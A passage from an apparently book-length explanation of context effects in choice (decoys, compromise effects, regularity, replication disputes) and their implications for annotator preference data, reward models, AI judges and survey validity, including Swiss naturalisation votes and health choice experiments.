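They suggested several explanations. A decoy with a quality rating of 40 widens the range of ratings, which might make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widens the range further and had no larger effect, so the wider range can't fully explain the result. Students may also have assumed at first that every beer on the list was popular, and then inferred from a second cheap beer that many people buy cheap beer. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested the popularity explanation with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it.

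Another possible explanation is that people can easily see that the target beats the decoy. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) formally models people as unsure what each option is worth to them and as finding comparisons easier when the options are similar or one dominates the other. Suppose a buyer thinks that each of three options could be worth anything from 0 to 100, and he can tell only that the target beats the decoy. This raises the target's expected value from 50 to 67 and lowers the decoy's to 33. The competitor's stays at 50 because he has learned nothing about it, so he picks the target.

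### Regularity

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) was already known to fail for red and blue buses. The decoy effect is a problem for a much weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing any of the others. If the set A is part of a larger set B, then for every option x in A,

P(x | A) ≥ P(x | B)

As late as 1977, Duncan Luce wrote that no experiment had yet contradicted this condition.

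In every random utility model, adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one. Suppose that, once the random parts of a person's utilities are drawn, the first of three cars has the highest utility. That person would also choose it over the second car if the third were not on offer. The first car's share must therefore be at least as large when only the first two cars are offered as when all three are. This holds however the random parts are distributed or correlated, and however much tastes differ, so it also applies to the correlated probit and the mixed logit.

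In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 44% of students chose one of the cars when there were two, and 66% chose it when there was also a decoy. A mixed logit lets preferences for the car vary from person to person, but if it predicts that 44% of people choose the car over its competitor, it can't predict a higher share when more cars are added.

A third option can also change the relative shares of the other two without violating regularity. In the following invented example, the target starts with 40% and the competitor with 60%.

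| What the third option does | Target | Competitor | Third option | Which models allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes from both in proportion | 36% | 54% | 10% | Multinomial logit |
| Takes only from the target | 30% | 60% | 10% | Mixed logit, but not multinomial logit |
| Takes only from the competitor | 40% | 50% | 10% | Mixed logit, but not multinomial logit |
| Sends people to the target | 50% | 48% | 2% | No random utility model |

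In the last two rows, the target gains relative to the competitor, but only the last row violates regularity. Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

The evidence that decoys violate regularity is weaker than the evidence that they shift relative shares. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably changed relative shares but only weakly raised the target's absolute share. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995), found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

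### The replication dispute of 2014

By 2014 the decoy effect was a standard topic in marketing courses. In his bestseller *Predictably Irrational*, Dan Ariely described a decoy that raised an option's share from 32% to 84% among his business students. But in 2014 two teams reported in the *Journal of Marketing Research* that they had mostly failed to produce the effect.

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies, including a failed attempt to replicate Ariely's result. They suspected that the effect depends on describing products only in numbers, as Huber and colleagues had done. Real shoppers look at the picture on a television instead of reading that its quality is 7.3.

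| How the products appeared | Studies | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus pictures or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute seen, tasted or otherwise not given as a number | 27 | 0 |

(The categories come from their summary, which accounts for 37 of the 38 studies.)

In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a grape one diluted to half strength. Adding the diluted drink cut the normal grape one's share from 53% to 39%, whereas a decoy effect would have raised it. In another, the researchers added "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two real brands of bottled water. The share of the brand it resembled fell from 70% to 52%, although only 2% chose the decoy. The researchers call this a repulsion effect. It violates regularity too, because the competitor's share rose.

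Across the first 19 studies, all with attributes of this kind, the target's share fell by 5.9 points on average and the decoy received 6.2% of the choices, so the competitor's average share hardly changed. This is the pattern of the red and blue buses, which a mixed logit can represent.

The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from studies in which they changed only the display. People chose between a small prize they were likely to win and a large one they were unlikely to win, or between an expensive television and a cheaper one with a worse picture. The target was the large prize in the first choice and the cheaper television in the second.

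| Target | Display of chance or picture quality | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Number | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photo | 53% | 35% |

When the researchers repeated the television study with 4,033 web users, the target's raw share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it. The effect appeared only after they assumed that everyone who chose the decoy had clicked at random and removed a matching number of random clicks from the other options.

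*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the decoy effect, using 73 choice sets from 23 product classes. One set offered Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a generic cola as the decoy. Only 11 of the attempts produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than expected given the size of the studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

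Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal. They accepted that the effect has limits but argued that many of the failed studies lacked the conditions it needs. People have to notice that the target dominates the decoy, and they must not already have a firm preference between the target and the competitor. For example, putting a moldy orange next to a fresh one will not lead someone who dislikes oranges to choose the fresh one.

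This explains some of the failures. In the study of hotel rooms, 13% of people chose the decoy, a room with slightly worse decor than the target at the same price, so it can't have been obvious to everyone that the decoy was worse. But the reply doesn't explain the result with the wheels. In the second gambling study, the target paid $33 and the decoy paid $30, with the same chance of winning. Almost nobody chose the decoy with either display, yet the effect appeared only with the numbers.

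### Later replications

Since 2014, other researchers have found the effect with bar graphs, scatter plots and rectangles whose areas people had to judge, so it doesn't require numerals. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, argue that the effect depends on whether the attributes differ in quantity, like bars of different lengths, or in kind, like cherry and grape. Their explanation fits most of the results, though a shaded wheel also shows a quantity and produced no effect.

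Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had people choose among apartments shown in several displays. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data, which makes it harder to publish only the successes. The effect appeared in all the main display conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the attributes appeared as numbers or graphs, but not on whether the table had one apartment per row or per column.

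The order of the options can even reverse the effect. Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier reanalysis of choices among three shapes arranged in a row. When the target and the decoy were next to each other, the effect was strong in three of the four possible orders and weak or absent in the fourth. When the competitor stood between them, the decoy strongly reduced the target's share. Averaging over all six orders leaves only a small effect because these opposing results partly cancel.

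In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul paid people to make a quick choice that they could later revise. The decoy effect first rose and then fell as people took more time.

There is less evidence from shops. In 1982, Huber and colleagues proposed adding decoys to real catalogues and counting the orders. In 2025, Devine, Goulding and colleagues still noted in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that there was little research on the effect in real purchases.

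The decoy effect is fairly dependable when people compare a few options on the same two measurable attributes, but there is little sign of it when they taste drinks or choose between films.

### Which annotators see a third answer

An annotator who compares two answers sees no third one, so a decoy can't influence her. Other ways of collecting feedback are exposed:

- She picks the best of several answers.
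- She ranks a list. For its InstructGPT models in 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, and then split each ranking into pairs. The rows of such a dataset look like ordinary comparisons, but the annotator saw the whole list.
- She rates several answers displayed side by side.
- A user picks one of several drafts or suggested replies.

Decoys can easily arise by accident when the same chatbot writes all the answers on a list. The list might contain a short answer, a long one, and a nearly identical long one with a mistake.

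If annotators reacted like the students choosing cars, adding a decoy would move the target's score from 0.24 below the competitor's (a 44% share in a pair) to 0.66 above it (66% against 34%). Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) point out in *Learning Choice Functions* that a model that scores each option separately, as a reward model does, cannot represent preferences that depend on the other options. The target's extra votes would raise its score as if they reflected quality, and the model would keep giving such answers high scores when no decoy is present.

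It is not known whether annotators react this way. The experiments described above used products, gambles and shapes, not chatbot answers. An answer in prose seems more like a drink than like a pair of numbers, which suggests a weak effect or none. But a flaw is easy to spot when two answers are otherwise almost identical, and annotators often work quickly, so the effect could still appear. A simple, direct test would be to show some annotators two answers and others the same two plus a spoiled copy of one. Detecting a nine-point shift with 80% power would take roughly 480 choices in each group, many more than the 33 to 40 in the original experiment.

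### Bad copies in pairwise data

Dominated answers can also distort a reward model that learns only from pairs, even if annotators' preferences don't change. Huber and colleagues noted that a single utility scale cannot describe a set of options that includes a dominated one. If everyone prefers the target to the decoy, the gap between the two scores has to be infinite. The competitor must then be infinitely far from at least one of them, but people are closely divided between the competitor and each of the other two.

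The same problem arises in a milder form if a few people make mistakes. Suppose B is a good answer in a different style from A, A′ is a copy of A with an error, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Pair | Annotators' choices | Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 43% | 57% |
| A over A′ | 98% | 84% |
| B over A′ | 65% | 79% |

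Most annotators prefer B to A, but the reward model gives A the higher score. A beats its own bad copy, A′, nearly every time, while B beats A′ only 65% of the time because some people prefer A's style even with the error. The model is again ranking answers by Borda count, and the result looks just like a decoy effect, even though every annotator saw only two answers at a time and had consistent tastes. A mixed logit could fit all three percentages because it allows for people who like A to also like A′. A developer who creates easy training pairs by spoiling good answers should therefore spoil answers of every style equally often.

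### Decoys for AI judges

An AI judge can read a long list of answers in one prompt, so a decoy in the list could affect its choice. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues gave language models choices modeled on those of Huber and colleagues, with frying pans, phones, cars and real estate. They measured the decoy effect as the target's share of choices with a decoy minus its share without one. For GPT-4, the effect was 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product and 5 points when it was the cheaper one.

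The researchers concluded that training on instructions and human feedback generally strengthens human-like biases, but their results for decoys are mixed. The original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option on the list, whatever it was. Because the researchers used every possible order, a model that always picks the last option chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −17 points. GPT-3's scores of −15 and −17 look like repulsion but are close to what list position alone would produce. The rise after further training therefore partly reflects models starting to choose based on the options' content rather than their position. Flan-T5, a Google model trained on instructions, scored −18 when the target was the expensive product. It chose the more expensive product almost every time, and when the decoy cost even more, it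 sometimes chose the decoy. All these models are now long out of date.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) reports a much larger test. It studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The main experiments cost under $7. The texts were mostly customer requests, such as questions to a bank, and the options were possible labels for them. For each text, the researchers first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

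They measured how much the third label shifted the log-odds between the first two. Under IIA, the log-odds would not change. On the customer requests, the typical (root-mean-square) shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, depending on the added label. Random variation between identical calls produced shifts of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 changes a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. With 255 labels on the list, the shift reached about 1.

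Adding a label similar to the wrong answer had the opposite of a decoy effect. It took probability from the wrong answer and moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the correct one. When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas IIA predicts a fall to about 49%. Jev therefore gave the paraphrase probability taken mostly from the wrong answer, much as a new blue bus takes riders mostly from the red bus.

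The added labels were similar to the originals but not dominated by them, and the researchers left testing regularity and true decoys to future work. The task also had correct answers, unlike a choice between two styles of reply. The study is good evidence that one decision model's probabilities depend on the whole list, but it doesn't show whether an AI judge would favor an answer because a worse copy of it is on the list.

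The researchers also tested a remedy, which was to ask Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then had no appreciable effect, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. A small open language model that read all the labels in one prompt was far less stable than Jev, with typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. An AI judge that reads several answers in one prompt works more like the small model, so a developer who uses one should at least check whether its verdict on two answers changes when a third is added.

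## The middle option: the compromise effect and models that allow for context

A decoy changes people's choices by being plainly worse than another option. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, reported that a third option that isn't plainly worse can also change choices if it puts one of the others in the middle, which he called the compromise effect. Chatbot answers to the same prompt often range from short to long or from blunt to cautious, so an annotator who sees three of them will usually see a middle one.

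### Calculators, batteries and televisions

Simonson gave 372 students in marketing courses a series of choices between products described by two attributes. One set of questions concerned $12 calculators, and those with more functions were more likely to need repair within two years. The five calculators had 8 to 40 functions, and each student saw three neighboring ones.

| Calculator | Share at the edge of the set | Share in the middle |
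|---|---|---|
| 16 functions, 3% chance of repair | 26% | 48% |
| 24 functions, 5% chance of repair | 36% and 47% (two sets) | 45% |
| 32 functions, 7% chance of repair | 29% | 40% |

Some of these gains may reflect only weaker competition. The 16-function calculator was the middle option when its rivals had 8 and 24 functions, and perhaps few students wanted one with only 8.

The battery questions avoid this problem. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasts 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasts 14 hours, with a 4% risk. The list also described a third battery but marked it as unavailable.

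| Unavailable battery | Share of 12-hour battery | Share of 14-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, no corrosion | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

Both groups could choose from the same two batteries, so every random utility model predicts the same shares in both groups. The actual shares differed by 26 points, and with about 124 students in each group, the standard error of that difference is around six points. An apartment's share likewise rose from 50% to 66% when the list included an unavailable apartment that was closer to campus but shabbier.

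Another possible explanation for these results is that some students may have assumed the 16-hour battery had sold out because people want long-lasting batteries, and picked the 14-hour one for that reason. Simonson printed each attribute's range across the whole market beside the options, so students didn't have to guess from the list what was normal. But they could still have guessed from the sold-out option what was popular.

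All the televisions were available. When the third set was expensive and had a perfect picture, 51% chose the $350 television and 23% the $299 one. When the third set was cheap and had a poor picture, the shares were 43% and 48%. Each third set seems to have raised the share of the television most like it relative to the other one's, whereas a new blue bus takes most of its riders from the red bus, its closest substitute.

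Simonson reports an average gain of 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle over 11 comparisons, though the gains calculated from his printed shares average closer to 16. Eight of the gains were significant at the 5% level and a ninth at the 10% level. One mouthwash did worse in the middle, with a 47% share there and 52% at one of the edges.

### Choosing what is safe from criticism

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they have the best reasons for. The middle option lets them say that they took both attributes into account. If so, the effect should be stronger when people expect to defend their choices. To test this, he told half the students that their answers were confidential, and the other half that the class would see their choices by name and might ask them to explain.

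In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was stronger in the second group. In the main study it was only 2.6 points stronger on average, a difference that was not significant and came entirely from mouthwash. The warning may have been too weak. Students who received it rated the likelihood that the class would evaluate their choices at only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. However, the decoy effect grew significantly under the same warning.

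Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify. Some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy". People therefore seem to choose the middle option more to avoid criticism than because they have good reasons for it. But when 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing, most of those who took the middle option said they chose it because it was in the middle.

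Annotators may be in a similar position if a supervisor checks their work or the company measures how often they agree with colleagues. An annotator who is unsure what others will say has a reason to pick the answer nobody would object to. Whether annotators do this is an open question, but a company could test it by telling only some of them that it will review their choices.

### Value measured from the worst on offer

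Simonson summarized his results with a logit that included an extra term for the middle option:

utility = 1.40 × (value of its attributes) + 0.63 × (1 if it is in the middle, otherwise 0)

Among three otherwise equal options, the extra 0.63 raises the middle one's share of choices from 33% to 48%. This describes the effect, but someone has to mark the middle option by hand, which is hard when products have many attributes.

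Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, in *Alternative Models for Capturing the Compromise Effect*, complained that choice modelers had neglected the effect, and proposed four models in which it arises from the attributes themselves. One of them, the contextual concavity model, measures each part-worth from the lowest one in the set:

Vⱼ(S) = Σₖ (vⱼₖ − mₖ(S))ᶜ

Here vⱼₖ is option j's part-worth for attribute k, and mₖ(S) is the lowest part-worth for that attribute among the options in the set S. If the exponent c is below 1, the first step up from the worst option counts for more than the next. An option that is decent on both attributes then beats one that is excellent on one and worst on the other.

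Suppose three televisions have the invented part-worths below, which add up to 3 for each of them, and c is 0.5.

| Television | Picture | Price | Value without the cheap one | Value with all three | Share with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 26% |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 47% |
| Cheap | 0 | 3 | – | 1.41 | 26% |

Without the cheap television, the other two split the market evenly. Adding it lowers the worst picture quality on offer from 1 to 0, so the middle television now gets credit for its picture as well as its price. An ordinary logit, which corresponds to c = 1, would give each television a third of the market. In two applications, the context models by Kivetz and colleagues fitted and predicted people's choices better than the standard model, in which a product has the same value whatever the other options are.

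### A term for every group of other options

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network to learn how the set matters. They start from a very general logit that McFadden and colleagues introduced in the 1970s, in which each option's utility can depend on the whole set:

P(j | S) = exp(uⱼ(S)) / Σₖ exp(uₖ(S))

This formula can reproduce any pattern of choices, because an analyst can always set uⱼ(S) to the logarithm of the share that j received in S. For the same reason it predicts nothing about a new set until someone restricts it. Zhang and colleagues split the utility into a base value, a first-order term for each other option, a second-order term for each pair of other options, and so on. If C lies between B and D, its utility when all three are on offer is

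u(C) = v(C) + v(C; B) + v(C; D) + v(C; B, D)

A decoy effect is a positive first-order term, since the decoy alone raises the target's utility. The compromise effect is a positive second-order term, v(C; B, D), because C is in the middle only if there is an option on each side. If this term is set to Simonson's 0.63 and all others to zero, each pair splits 50–50, but C gets 48% when all three options are offered.

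However, first-order terms alone can produce the same choices. Suppose B and D each lose 0.63 when the other is present, and all other terms are zero. Every pair still splits evenly, and C still gets 48% of the choices among three. The result could therefore mean that people like the middle option or that the two extremes make each other less attractive, and no amount of choice data can distinguish these explanations. The data do identify how much adding D changes the gap between C and B, which is 0.63 in both versions.

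The network computes the utilities in five steps:

1. It turns each option's attributes into a list of numbers.
2. It averages weighted versions of these lists into a summary of the whole set.
3. It adjusts each option's numbers by an amount that depends on both the summary and the option's original numbers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. In the basic version, each round raises the highest order of interaction by one, so the analyst can cap the order by limiting the number of rounds.
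5. It adds up each option's final numbers with learned weights, which gives the utility.

Zhang and colleagues report results as the average negative log-probability of the choices in a test set, the same loss developers use to train reward models. The table converts this loss into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model assigned to the option people chose. RUMnet is a neural network that stays within the random utility model.

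| Test data | Plain logit | RUMnet | First-order context only | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | – | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Bay Area shopping trips | 17.8% | – | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Bay Area work trips | 38.7% | – | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| London trips | 42.1% | 50.5% | – | 52.6% |
| Expedia hotel searches | 7.2% | 7.6% | – | 8.0% |

DeepHalo did best on all five datasets, but most of its lead over the plain logit on the London trips doesn't require context, since RUMnet, which has no context terms, achieves four fifths of the same improvement. On the Bay Area trips, the researchers tested first-order terms alone and still got most of the improvement. On the shopping trips, allowing terms above the second order lowered the training loss only from 1.5339 to 1.5331.

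The results also don't show how often people compromise, because context terms capture ordinary substitution as well. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with invented market shares for soft drinks, in which nearly everyone who wants a cola prefers Pepsi to Coke. When only Coke and 7-Up are available, each gets half the market. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. The fitted model correctly shows Pepsi lowering Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's, but nobody in this market has changed their mind about Coke. Coke loses share because it and Pepsi appeal to the same people, as the red and blue buses do.

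### Do language-model copies of people compromise?

Context may not affect an AI judge's choices in the way it affects people's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are language-model copies of individual survey respondents. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 preregistered studies.

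One of these studies looked for context effects and found the decoy effect in people but not in their twins. It found no compromise effect in either group. The main text describes both results as failures of the twins and as signs that they are too rational. That is fair for the decoy effect, but on the compromise effect the twins matched the people they were copying. The absence of a compromise effect in people also suggests that it is less dependable than Simonson's averages imply.

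GPT-4 did show a large decoy effect in some of the tests by Itzhak and colleagues, perhaps because those tests were modeled on a famous experiment. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to behave as the published literature predicts when a test is well known. In a classic organ donation study, for example, the twins strongly favored whichever option was the default, although the people did not. With a newer question about green energy, the people favored the default and the twins did not.

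A developer therefore can't measure context effects on an AI judge and assume that annotators share them, or the reverse. The twins were also poor stand-ins in general. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, and for 154 of those outcomes the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better overall.

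### When the list ends up in the score

An ordinary reward model has no term like v(C; B, D), so it would treat a preference for the middle of a list as a property of the answer. It would do the same with the extra votes an answer gets from a decoy.

Suppose annotators see a short, a medium and a long answer to each prompt and pick the best. If they saw only two of the answers, they would split evenly, but when all three are shown, the medium answer gets Simonson's bonus of 0.63 for being in the middle. A reward model fitted to these three-way choices scores the medium answer 0.63 higher than the others. If the chatbot gave all three equally often before tuning and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, the tuned chatbot gives the medium answer 99.6% of the time, even though annotators would not favor it overall when comparing it with either of the others alone.

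The favored length can also change from one round to the next, because annotators were rewarding an answer's position in the list rather than its length. Once the chatbot writes mostly medium answers, the next round of lists will contain slightly shorter and slightly longer versions of these, and the middle answer may be a different length.

A model that reads all the candidates together can represent the middle option's bonus separately from its base value. Zhang and colleagues mention aligning language models as a use for choice models, although their experiments cover only drinks, hotels, trips and artificial data. A developer could fit such a model to annotators' choices from lists, then drop the context terms and train the chatbot on the base values alone. The context terms would help predict what annotators pick, but the chatbot would not learn to seek the bonus. This makes sense for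 a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, because its user sees no list.

The difficulty is that the base value isn't fully identified. When A and B are the only options, the gap between their utilities is

[v(A) + v(A; B)] − [v(B) + v(B; A)]

and choices between the two reveal only the total. If A beats B by 1 unit, its base value might be 1 unit higher, or the base values might be equal and A might gain 1 unit from standing next to B. Dropping the context terms leaves a gap of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The developer has to add an assumption, such as that pairs contain no context effects. That is a reasonable convention for the compromise effect, which needs three options, and it gives the developer a test. If the base values are right, they should predict the choices of annotators who see only two answers.

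Some context terms are also worth keeping. An annotator may not notice that an answer gives the wrong date until she sees another answer with the right one. The second answer then lowers the first one's utility because she has learned something from it. A rule that removed every effect of the other answers would remove this correction too. A developer should keep the terms as well if the product shows users several drafts at once, since these users will choose from a list as the annotators did.

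It seems best to include context terms when fitting choices from lists, then decide which ones to use based on what the user will see. For a chatbot that gives single answers, it is simpler to collect comparisons between pairs, since a pair has no middle option.

### The reference answer in AI judging

Even with pairs, someone has to decide what to compare each answer with. Comparing every chatbot with every other is expensive, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have an AI judge compare each chatbot's answers with those of a single reference model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the reference, using 750 prompts and five judges. For each judge, it also compared all 231 pairs of models and used the resulting ranking as the standard.

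The choice of reference made a considerable difference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reported rank correlations imply that 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order with the best reference, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and 21 with the worst, OpenAI's o3. The correlation with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and the worst reference, depending on the judge. Changing the judge while comparing all pairs made a difference of 0.18.

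The strongest and the weakest models made the worst references, and models of middling ability made the best. The judge sees only two answers at a time, so this pattern does not come from a preference for the middle option. o3's answers beat those of every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't show which of the losing models is better. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of the prompts separated a typical pair of models, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, a weaker model.

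More prompts help, but the standard benchmark has too few. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, reliably detecting this takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the reference, getting that many requires 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains. They recommend comparing all pairs when there are only a few models, and otherwise choosing a reference close in ability to the models under test.

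The same problem could arise in training if a developer rewards a chatbot for beating a fixed reference answer. As the chatbot improves, it will win almost every comparison, and its good and very good answers will earn nearly the same reward. Using answers from a recent version of the chatbot as the reference would keep the comparisons close. But a 60% win rate against the new reference would mean something different from 60% against the old one, so the developer would need some direct comparisons between the two references to put the rewards on the same scale.

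## Swiss citizenship votes: do survey choices match behavior?

People may not choose in real life as they do in surveys, which is a more basic problem than the effect of decoys and middle options on what they pick from a list. The BART forecast could not settle this question because it used revealed choices. A better test comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to vote on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens.

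### Real votes on real applicants

Before each of these referendums, voters received a leaflet with a short description of the applicant, including age, sex, country of origin, education and language skills. They voted in secret, and an applicant with more yes than no votes became Swiss. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) measured how much each attribute had mattered in these votes, then tested whether a survey about invented applicants would produce the same results.

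Such a comparison is rarely possible. A shopper who buys a laptop bag has seen and touched it, and the analyst can't tell which of its qualities persuaded her. Most Swiss voters presumably knew little about an applicant beyond the leaflet, so the researchers could put the same information in their survey.

Applicants' origin mattered by far the most in the votes. Rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the rate by about three points, while sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference.

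### Five survey designs

The referendums ended in 2003, and the survey took place in 2014. Interviewers recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the municipalities that had held the votes. Each person answered ten questions in one of five designs. The vignette designs described applicants in a short paragraph, as the leaflets had, and the conjoint designs described them in a table, like a résumé. The main results cover respondents aged 30 or over who reported having voted in the referendums.

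The table shows how far, in percentage points, the survey's 21 attribute effects were from those in the votes. The last column shows the correlation, across the real applicants, between the rejection rates predicted from the survey and those predicted from the votes.

| Design | Task | Mean error | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | Accept or reject each of two applicants | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
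| Paired conjoint, forced choice | Choose one of two applicants | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Paired vignette | Accept or reject each of two applicants | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Single conjoint | Accept or reject one applicant | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Single vignette | Accept or reject one applicant | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university sample | Choose one of two applicants | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The paired conjoint did best on every measure and reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single vignette looked most like the real leaflet, but it showed no statistically significant effect of origin.

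The mean errors make the other designs look better than they were. Only four of the 21 effects, those for Turkey and three parts of the former Yugoslavia, were large in the votes, so by a rough calculation even a survey that found no effects would have had a mean error of three or four points. The correlations are more informative, and the paired conjoint's is much higher than those of the other designs.

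### Why pairs may help

Hainmueller and colleagues think people pay more attention when they see two applicants side by side. Some respondents accept everyone to get through a survey quickly, which pulls every estimated effect towards zero. In the paired conjoint, 56% of respondents accepted all their applicants, compared with 72% in the single vignette. Respondents in the paired designs also spent about 60% more time on their decisions.

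These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ten paired questions contain 20 applicants and ten single questions contain only ten. Someone with a 95% chance of accepting each applicant will accept all ten 60% of the time, but all 20 only 36% of the time. Spending 60% more time on twice as many applicants also means spending less time on each. Pairs may help simply because a two-column table shows at a glance where the applicants differ.

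The forced-choice design, which is most like an annotator's task, had one large error. Applicants born in Switzerland had a 21-point advantage in the survey that they had not had in the votes. Perhaps respondents who would have accepted both applicants needed a tie-breaker and used an attribute they would otherwise have ignored. An annotator choosing between two good answers has the same problem, and her choice may reflect a quality that hardly matters to her.

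The last row of the table comes from students and staff of a university in Zurich, who answered the forced-choice questions. They showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalized German and Austrian ones by 10 and 8 points relative to Dutch ones. Fourteen of the 21 effects differed significantly from those in the votes. This shows that a good questionnaire cannot make up for asking the wrong people, which also matters to a company that hires annotators from one narrow group. Nobody knows how the students and staff would have voted, so the differences do not show that they misreported their own preferences.

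### Effects, shares and single choices

Even the paired conjoint got the overall level wrong. It predicted a rejection rate of 21%, and the actual rate was 37%. A survey or a reward model can be right or wrong about three separate things:

- **Relative attribute effects:** how much more one attribute matters than another.
- **Overall shares:** how many people will choose each option.
- **A single person's choice:** what this particular person will do.

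The Swiss survey got the effects right but the shares wrong. In a choice model, that kind of error belongs in the constant, as did the error in Kenneth Train's forecast for walking to BART. A forecast can also get the shares right while predicting individual choices poorly. If 60% of people choose A over B, a forecaster who assigns A to a random 60% of them and B to the rest gets the shares right but predicts each person's choice correctly only 52% of the time. The Swiss data can't be used to test predictions of individual choices because the ballots were secret.

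A Bradley-Terry reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, but not how many people would find either one acceptable. Similarly, the forced-choice survey could not measure the overall rejection rate, because its design fixed that rate at 50%.

### Predicting what patients do

Health researchers have tested whether survey answers match individual people's later choices. They ask people to choose between described treatments or services, which is called a discrete choice experiment. Later they check medical records to see what the same people did. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) found 14 such studies and pooled ten of them. The surveys had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%.

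Sensitivity is the proportion of people who used a service for whom the survey had predicted that they would. Specificity is the proportion of people who did not use it for whom the survey had predicted that they would not. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 people get a vaccination:

| | Survey predicts yes | Survey predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| 700 who get vaccinated | 623 | 77 |
| 300 who don't | 144 | 156 |

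Predictions of yes are then right 81% of the time, and predictions of no 67%. Overall, 78% of the predictions are right, a modest improvement on the 70% we would get by assuming that everyone will get vaccinated.

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018), the first analysis of this kind, pooled six studies with 844 predictions, of which 75% were correct. But 76% of the people had used the service, so predicting yes for everyone would have been just as accurate without a survey.

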